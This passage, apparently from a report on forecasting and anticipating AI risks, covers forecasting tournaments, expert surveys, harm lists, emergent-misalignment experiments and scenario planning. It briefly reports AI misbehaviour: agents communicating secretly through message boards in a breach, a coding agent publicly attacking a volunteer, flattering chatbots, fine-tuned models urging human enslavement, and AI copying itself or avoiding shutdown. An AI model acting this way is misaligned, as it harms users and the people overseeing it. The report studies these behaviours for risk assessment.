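| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 items. The experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $3.50, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts may simply have expected faster progress in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate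 on climate technology.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. An assessor with a usable trend should therefore start from it and ask experts for reasons to depart from it.

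The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants' short-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-term risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results so far give no reason to trust either the 3% or the 0.38% more than the other. They do undermine a common reason for preferring the lower figure, which is that superforecasters are better at predicting AI.

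### Where the disagreement comes from

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks in spring 2023. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4.

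The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement.

The two groups also expected broadly similar things by 2030. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. Their estimate will drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. The weighted average is still 25%, but the person expects to learn a lot. The best crux that the two groups shared was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

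The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems and gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. The 2026 breach at Hugging Face came closer to showing such behaviour than anything available to them in 2023.

The two groups disagreed mostly about how fast events would unfold after AI became powerful. Both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

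In a survey after the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction again, this time assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so different expectations about when such AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap.

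The remaining differences were more like differences in general outlook. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Learning more about AI would not settle which comparison is right. This is an example of Knight's difficulty in choosing a class of similar events.

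### Biological risk

Forecasters can agree more closely when an experiment provides direct evidence on their question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the same institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

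Most participants expected AI to reach that standard only after 2030. Tests in 2025 indicated that a model had already reached it, and *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, treats this as a serious underestimate of AI. If the experts meant their conditional forecast, their current estimate should have been 1.5% rather than the lower figure. An assessor who uses a conditional forecast therefore has to check whether the condition has already been met.

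Nobody will soon be able to tell from the record of epidemics which estimate is more accurate. The chance of 20 years without such an epidemic is 94% if the annual risk is 0.3% and still 74% if it is 1.5%, so going that long without one would be consistent with either estimate.

Parts of the argument can be tested sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices with language models did no better on the core tasks than those with only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters' predictions were closer to the results than those of specialists in biosecurity and virology. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of estimates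 became notably narrower. Participants also said they would expect twice the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

The narrower range does not prove that the new estimates are right, since people who see each other's estimates tend to converge anyway. But participants in the 2022 tournament also saw each other's estimates and hardly changed their own, which suggests that the trial itself had some effect.

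### A panel that answers every month

To track how opinion changes as AI develops, the institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed completely, their forecasts would therefore still cover a wide range of possible futures.

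In April and May 2026, panellists predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured on METR's scale. The starting point was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. While the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted increase had already occurred with more than seven months left in the year.

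The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double roughly every seven months, which was METR's published trend in early 2025. With the doubling time of 4.2 months that AISI had since calculated from METR's results, the forecast would have been about 6 hours. The median forecast for reaching eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Even at METR's slower trend since 2019, the horizon would pass eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, but an assessor should ask for those reasons before using the 2030 date.

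The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is easy to misquote. The median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, but it comes with several conditions:

- The AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.
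- More than half of the panellists must agree that such a system exists.
- The year assumes that all this happens before 2100, which the median expert rates at 80%.

Combining the medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. A footnote to the same announcement defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so even a careful reader could mistake which event the date refers to.

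An organiser can misreport a correct answer, as happened in an earlier round. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid progress" best matched events. The average prediction was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But if everyone were certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority for it would be zero. The institute corrected its wording after critics explained the mistake, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

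### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. These surveys reach far more people than the tournament did, but respondents answer only once, without discussion or payment for accuracy.

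The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Journalists can therefore report the same answers as "1 in 20" or "1 in 6".

About 15% of those invited took part, compared with 17% in 2022, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. If half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, the share of all invitees who would do so could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 92.5%, if all of them would. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but a large number of responses does not by itself narrow these limits. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

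The wording of the questions had large effects on the answers. Some respondents estimated the chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, and their median was 10%. The median for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind was 5%, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation 69 years later, in 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile, because every occupation should be open to automation soon after machines can do every task better than people.

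The answer format affects estimates even more when people have not thought about a subject before. In a public survey linked to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The first figure is about 750,000 times the second, though the two versions of the question also came with different examples. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected. That is plausible, but the format could still change their estimates by a factor of ten or a hundred.

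### Should extinction probabilities inform policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. In their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, known as a reference class, but human extinction through AI has none. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. AI's own record does not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that counting deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low risk, but the count would describe today's technology and not the systems people are worried about.

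A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, yet they can estimate the chance of one from thousands of smaller impacts and the physics of collisions. AI risk depends on research and politics, and neither has a comparable theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record reveals little about how well they estimate tiny risks, because scoring rules hardly penalise exaggerating them. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, ten thousand times too high. This worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.0001, the same as saying 51% about a fair coin. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would require scoring about a trillion forecasts with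 the Brier score, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

They suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They examine reasons for underestimation in less detail, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They advise anyone who must use the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' numbers. The 2025 results weaken the case for that advice, since the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI and about equally well overall.

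The main reply is the one Bayesians make to Knight: a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a measure costs $20 billion and would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a government values the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The measure is worth its price if the probability of the catastrophe is above

$20 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.04%

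A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the probability of extinction from AI were below 0.04%. Both medians in the 2022 tournament are above that threshold, so the disagreement between experts and superforecasters would not affect this decision. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 2%, and the two medians would lead to opposite decisions because one is above it and the other below. For this reason, a researcher quoted in cognitive scientist Marcus's newsletter recommends working out the decision thresholds before estimating any probability.

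The reply doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable, and it gives absurd results if the loss is big enough. Someone who values extinction at a thousand times $100 trillion needs a probability of only 0.00004% to justify the $20 billion, and nobody can tell whether the real probability is higher or lower. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of infinite reward makes belief in God rational.

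Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay objects that the risk could also be high, so governments should also check that their policies would be adequate in that case. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk, but that claim has no more of a reference class than the ones they criticise. Their case against relying on any particular extinction probability is strong, but their case for a particular policy needs separate support. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available on catastrophic AI risk but recommends other ways to express uncertainty besides probabilities.

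### Signs that a number carries information

An assessor can test an expert's probability before using it. The easiest test is to ask again in different words. The expert should give matching answers in percentages and in odds, and a higher probability for a longer period. If the answer changes with the wording from 5% to 0.01%, the expert has only a vague impression that either number could express.

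The expert should also be able to state a mechanism. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated the chance that advanced AI would seek power in harmful ways by assigning a probability to each step:

- developers can afford to build sufficiently capable systems (65%);
- they have strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
- safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%);
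- some systems in use then seek power and do great damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion worth (65%).

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 13.5%. Each is still a judgement, but a critic who would change only the third, to 10%, can see that the total falls to about 3.4%.

A useful long-range forecast also has consequences that people can check early. To find such consequences, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, and collected 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of AI risk. If an expert can't name any event in the next five years that would change their estimate, evidence can't correct that estimate.

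Past changes in an estimate also help show how uncertain it is. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that a group of forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. Each change may have been a reasonable response to new evidence, but an assessor who adopted the group's dates in any of those years would soon have had to replace them. The margin of error should therefore be at least as wide as the past swings.

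Finally, the expert needs a record on similar questions. Success at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting AI, and success at predicting AI test scores has so far been little evidence of skill at predicting extinction. More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over eight years tend to make similar forecasts for 2100, which the results from the first three years could not show.

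## Looking for harms that nobody has listed

Experts can give probabilities only for events that someone has thought to ask about, so a harm missing from the list gets no estimate. But assessors can check how complete earlier lists were and search for new harms in ways that don't depend on past cases.

### How two early lists held up

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to list the ways people could use AI to do harm. Its 26 authors looked about five years ahead and sorted threats by whether they affected digital, physical or political security. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks from language models. The table compares both lists with later events. Its verdicts were made with hindsight for this comparison and do not come from a published retrospective.

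| Later harm | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and voice-cloning fraud | Described both | Listed fraud and scams | Foreseen |
| Sexual deepfakes of private people | Described fake video, mainly as a political threat | Covered only language | Foreseen in kind, not in form |
| Propaganda planted where chatbots will learn it | Described disinformation and tampering with training data separately | Listed disinformation that models help to write | Foreseen in kind, not in form |
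| Mental-health crises among users of flattering chatbots | Covered only deliberate misuse | Listed excessive trust in humanlike chatbots | Foreseen in kind, not in form |
| Agents that coordinate without instruction | Described swarms of drones under an attacker's control | Not listed | Missed |
| An agent that publicly attacks someone who rejected its work | Covered only deliberate misuse | Not listed | Missed |

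Brundage and colleagues expected fake video but treated it mainly as propaganda. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018), which summarizes their advice, suggests certifying authentic images and videos as a defence against threats to political security. In 2019 the company Deeptrace classed 96% of the deepfake videos it could find online as pornography made without the subject's consent. A government that based its priorities on the 2018 advice would have protected politicians first, although most of the victims were women with no part in politics.

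Two of the other cases come from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests its proposed rules on ten incidents. In one, a network of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly targeted a volunteer who had rejected its proposed change to a piece of software.

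Chatbot flattery became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too agreeable. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of roughly 800 million people, but the figure does not show how many were already ill or whether the chatbot made them worse. Weidinger and colleagues had expected people to trust humanlike chatbots too much. A chatbot that learns to agree with users because they reward agreement is a more specific problem, and developers need a different test to find it.

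Neither list covers secret communication between agents. This happened through message boards in the Hugging Face breach, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) had already named collusion as one of three main ways groups of agents can fail, so an assessor who relied on the two older lists would have missed a harm described in the literature.

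The gap exists partly because the researchers limited their subjects. Brundage and colleagues left out accidents, and Weidinger and colleagues left out far-off abilities. Both choices were reasonable, but even combined, the two lists would have had no entry for an agent that causes harm without anyone misusing it.

Almost any list of what AI can do will leave out the harms people commit in reaction to it. *Beyond Misuse*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, describes alleged violence by opponents of AI. In one case, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". No court has established the allegations, but research on AI and terrorism had paid very little attention to violent opponents of AI.

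New lists can also repeat gaps in old ones. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), researchers have compiled their lists from academic literature, workshops, experts, past incidents, laws, government policies and other lists. Of these sources, only workshops and experts are likely to reveal a harm that nobody has written down.

The comparison favors lists with broad headings, since a heading like "manipulation" covers almost anything. It also doesn't count predicted harms that haven't occurred. In one of the 2018 scenarios, for example, a hijacked cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

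### Emergent misalignment

One experiment gave a result that researchers had not expected. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous activities to a user who was bored.

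The researchers ran two comparisons to find the cause. A model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code after they rewrote the requests to ask for flaws to use in a computer-security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. The assistant's deception of the user in the original examples also seems to matter.

Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying whether models can describe their own habits. Before publishing it, they gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that these researchers found the real results highly unexpected.

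Turner and colleagues then reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop, so cost had not delayed the discovery. Few people had seen a reason to train a model on one narrow task and then question it about unrelated topics.

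The evidence for emergent misalignment comes from controlled tests, not from recorded harm, and we can't infer from one surprise how many others remain. But the finding weakens the idea that experts would already have listed any failure that is easy to produce.

### Hazard analysis, open-ended testing and pre-mortems

Hazard analysis starts from the design of a system instead of from its past accidents. In one widely used version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every instruction in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. Take a developer's order to stop an AI agent:

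- nobody gives the order, although the agent is doing damage;
- someone gives the order when stopping is itself dangerous, such as halfway through a database repair;
- the order comes too late, or before another step that should precede it;
- the stop ends too soon, because the agent restarts before anyone has found the cause.

Analysts can find these hazards without a past case, but only those that involve connections in their diagram. If 1,000 agents each report to one operator, the diagram has 1,000 connections. If the agents can also post on a shared message board, any of 499,500 pairs of agents could influence each other, and an analyst who doesn't know about the board will examine none of them.

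Open-ended testing looks for anything odd in a finished model. Yu and colleagues recommend several forms of it, including programs that keep rewording a prompt, tests in which many agents interact, and websites where outsiders can submit failures they have found. They also ask the designers of fixed tests to state which risks their tests leave out. Designers had documented such gaps for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed.

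In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions, far more than people would usually write by hand. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinions back to them. More than two years later, OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update, which had gone through release checks that included no test for flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. In the matrix of knowns and unknowns, this was an unknown known, because open-ended testing had found the problem but OpenAI did not use the result when deciding on the release.

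In a pre-mortem, participants imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to explain why. Harvard's Belfer Center published one in 2026 about an AI-assisted terrorist attack. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper says the group wanted to help prevent such an attack, or at least to have a better-informed discussion ready if one happened. They set the threshold for an incident at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some AI laws use similar ones.

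Casper thinks the group could predict some features of the attack but not others. The attacker would probably use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a closed model with poor safeguards. He expects something to happen eventually and sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but he would not name a date. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because there is less open research on them and no major incident has occurred. Open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, so he expects an open model to match the hacking ability of leading models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026.

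The Belfer group began with a type of event that was already on every list, so its method is better at finding weak safeguards than new harms. To look for new harms, an assessor can systematically vary the features of a disaster. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) uses six features with two options each, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, which gives 64 combinations. When no listed harm fits a combination, the assessor can ask what would, but could still miss a harm that depends on a seventh feature.

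Emergent misalignment illustrates how the three approaches differ. A hazard analyst might have asked what would happen if training taught a model something its developer didn't intend, but could not have worked out the answer from a diagram. Testers could have found the effect if they had taken a model trained on code and asked it about other subjects. A pre-mortem group could have found it only by imagining a disaster with this cause, and the survey suggests that most experts would have thought the cause implausible.

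### Dark speculation

These methods find possible harms but do not say how likely they are. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a procedure that does both. They divide catastrophic events into three classes:

- observed events, which have already happened;
- imagined events, which someone has described in detail but which have not happened;
- unimagined events, which they label *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows".

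Events move only from unknown towards known. If every event has some chance of occurring, we will eventually learn of them all by waiting, but that means letting the catastrophes happen. Writing scenarios lets researchers study some of them beforehand.

Carpenter and colleagues want to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The record is a poor guide to the worst case even if the hazard doesn't change. Suppose the yearly losses from a hazard are independent and follow the same distribution. The worst loss of the next 50 years then has a 50% chance of exceeding the worst of the past 50, because the largest of the 100 yearly losses is equally likely to fall in either period. The record is even less useful for AI, because AI systems change.

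To estimate losses, Carpenter and colleagues use a compound loss process, a standard model in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random, λ times per year on average, and cost ξ each on average, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. If catastrophes happen once every five years on average (λ = 0.2) and cost an average of $10 billion each, the expected loss is $2 billion per year, although 82% of years have no loss. If each catastrophe's cost also has a standard deviation of $10 billion, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $6.3 billion, more than three times the average.

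The full model includes gradual changes in risk as well, but the procedure deliberately ignores them. It would not estimate a slow loss of human influence, for example. Each round has five steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has not happened.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate its rate and its cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have happened.
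4. The agency combines the observed and imagined losses into one estimate.
5. The agency publishes the story and the estimate, then starts on another story.

Writing O for observed events and I for imagined ones, the combined estimate of yearly catastrophic losses is

λ_O ξ_O + λ_I ξ_I

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history but picks up a share π of the imagined risk by chance, perhaps from news or conversation:

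λ_O ξ_O + π λ_I ξ_I

The second estimate is lower by (1 − π) λ_I ξ_I. Suppose observed catastrophes happen once every two years and cost $2 billion each, while imagined ones happen once every 50 years and cost $100 billion each. The expected yearly losses are $1 billion and $2 billion, so the combined estimate is $3 billion. An analyst who detects a quarter of the imagined risk would estimate $1.5 billion.

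This comparison assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the loss estimates, which make the result less precise but don't bias it. If the imagined catastrophe really happens once in 500 years, the correct total is $1.2 billion, and the analyst who mostly ignored the scenarios, at $1.5 billion, is much closer than the one who used them. Carpenter and colleagues' claim that even biased speculation is better than none holds only if the bias is not too large. Neither estimate includes unimagined events, and people who have worked through many scenarios may forget how much could still be missing.

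### Insurers and imaginary attacks

The precedent is an exercise the US government already runs under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, in which insurers must estimate what they would lose in specified attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of an American city. The scenario gives the time, place and affected area so that each insurer can work out which customers would have claims for property damage, lost business or injured workers.

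The exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. Cost is easier to estimate because an insurer can look up the buildings it covers in a given area, but it has no comparable records of how often such attacks happen. The same would be true of most AI catastrophes.

Carpenter and colleagues insist that the people who write the stories should not also estimate the probabilities. Someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe convincing may come to believe in it. An underwriter can read the same story sceptically and give it a very low rate. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the separation doesn't help, and the analyst who ignores the scenarios may do better. An inflated estimate does the most damage early on, because estimates for one type of risk are averaged over the rounds. It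 has half the weight after two rounds but only a twentieth after 20.

A good story should also include at least one point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, so that readers learn where to intervene. But publishing the stories could help attackers too. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose ones they haven't imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private. Their model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may encourage others. They have worked out the mathematics but not run the procedure, so nobody knows whether underwriters' estimates for AI scenarios would be any good.

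### When imagined disasters mislead

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as described. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this problem in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated, on average, a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension.

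Underwriters could make the same mistake with a vivid story about AI. To guard against it, an assessor can first ask how likely the broad class of events is, such as any AI-related failure that costs more than $1 billion, and then ask what share of that class would resemble the story. If the story is rated more likely than the whole class, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Imagining one danger can also distract people from another. According to an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center, senior US officials before the attacks of 11 September 2001 were so preoccupied with threats from states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) notes that the official inquiry blamed a "failure of imagination". Both accounts can be true, because officials had imagined attacks but not this one. The attackers combined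 hijacking with suicide attacks, both of which terrorists had used before. More scenarios about Iraq would not have helped, so the variety of scenarios matters more than their number.

Some terrorism researchers think that work on AI is repeating the mistake. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that many of the anticipated threats are still hypothetical and based more on worst-case speculation than on demonstrated use. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

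Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, fit this view. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that they said the group had used AI since 2023 to improve many parts of its operations, but none of the cases reached the level of a mass-casualty attack. Former members of one group are a small and unrepresentative sample. Still, a search limited to harms that kill at least 50 people could miss a series of small improvements that together kill more, and the article warns that such gains can add up to new abilities. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that AI developers should give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

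*p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues more broadly that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. Its writers, who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, recommend examining the actual path to a disaster. The early lists partly support the claim about new risks, since four of the six later harms had been foreseen, at least in general type. But the other two were on neither list, and emergent misalignment surprised experts even when they saw it described.

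The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the probabilities attached to imagined disasters, but a weaker reason to stop imagining them. Broekaret and Clarke take this middle position in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. They judge what the Islamic State might plausibly do with AI by how it adopted earlier technologies, but they also warn security agencies not to overlook rare, extreme events. A scenario of unknown probability can still be worth writing if it leads to an inexpensive check or safeguard.

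### Estimating how much is still missing

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the share of future events that will be of new kinds without knowing what those kinds are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method from their codebreaking work in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is

share of further incidents of unseen kinds ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of incidents

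If 20 of 100 incidents are the only one of their kind, about 20% of further incidents should be of kinds that are not yet on the list. If each incident were compared with the other 99, those 20 would look new. The next incident should be in much the same position when it is compared with the 100 on the list.

Another 100 incidents would then include about 20 of unlisted kinds, but would probably add fewer than 20 entries to the list because some of those incidents would share a kind. The estimate is imprecise for a sample this small. If ten other kinds had occurred exactly twice, the usual margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

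The estimate depends on how an assessor defines a kind of incident. Someone who records voice-cloning fraud by telephone and by video call separately will find more one-off incidents than someone who files both under "fraud". Duplicate reports would make the estimate too low, because anyone who counted them would mistake many one-off incidents for repeated ones. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, about four reports for each. News coverage could also make the estimate too high, because journalists prefer unusual stories.

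A more basic problem is that the method assumes future incidents come from the same source as past ones. It works for a fixed population, such as the words in an author's books or the butterflies on an island, but AI developers keep releasing systems that can do new things. Suppose that half of next year's incidents involve a new type of agent and that 60% of those are of new kinds, while the old rate of 20% still applies to the rest. Then 40% of all incidents are of new kinds, twice the estimate, and nobody could have learned this from last year's records. Incidents from 2021, for example, could not have included agents that coordinate through a message board, because no such agents were in use.

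The estimate also measures only how often new kinds of incident occur, not how much harm they do. A 20% share could be all minor errors or include a catastrophe.

An assessor can test the estimate by keeping the definitions fixed, calculating it from incidents up to the end of one year, and comparing it with the share of the next year's incidents that were of new kinds. If the estimate was 20% and the actual share was 40%, the systems or the reporting changed too much for the method to work. Analysts can use the same record to judge the searches described above. If they date every scenario they write, they can later check what share of the new kinds of incident they had already described. If that share stayed low after several years, it would mean that they were imagining the wrong things.

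## Using scenarios and making decisions under deep uncertainty

Governments have to set budgets and write laws for AI before anyone knows how fast it will improve or which harms will follow. When nobody trusts the probabilities, planners can still describe several futures and check how a policy would do in each. A scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future, which need not be the most likely one. Writing scenarios can uncover harms missing from existing lists, but governments mostly use scenarios to test plans.

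### How planners build a set of scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for departments to share, and explains how its staff built them. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the critical uncertainties, the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict.
2. Give each one an axis that runs between two extreme but plausible outcomes.
3. Combine the outcomes and discard combinations that contradict themselves.
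4. Write a full account of each future that remains.

The first version, from 2023, had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The team compared the outcomes in pairs and removed combinations that made no sense. For example, a future in which AI remains bad at most office work but replaces most office workers would be removed. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

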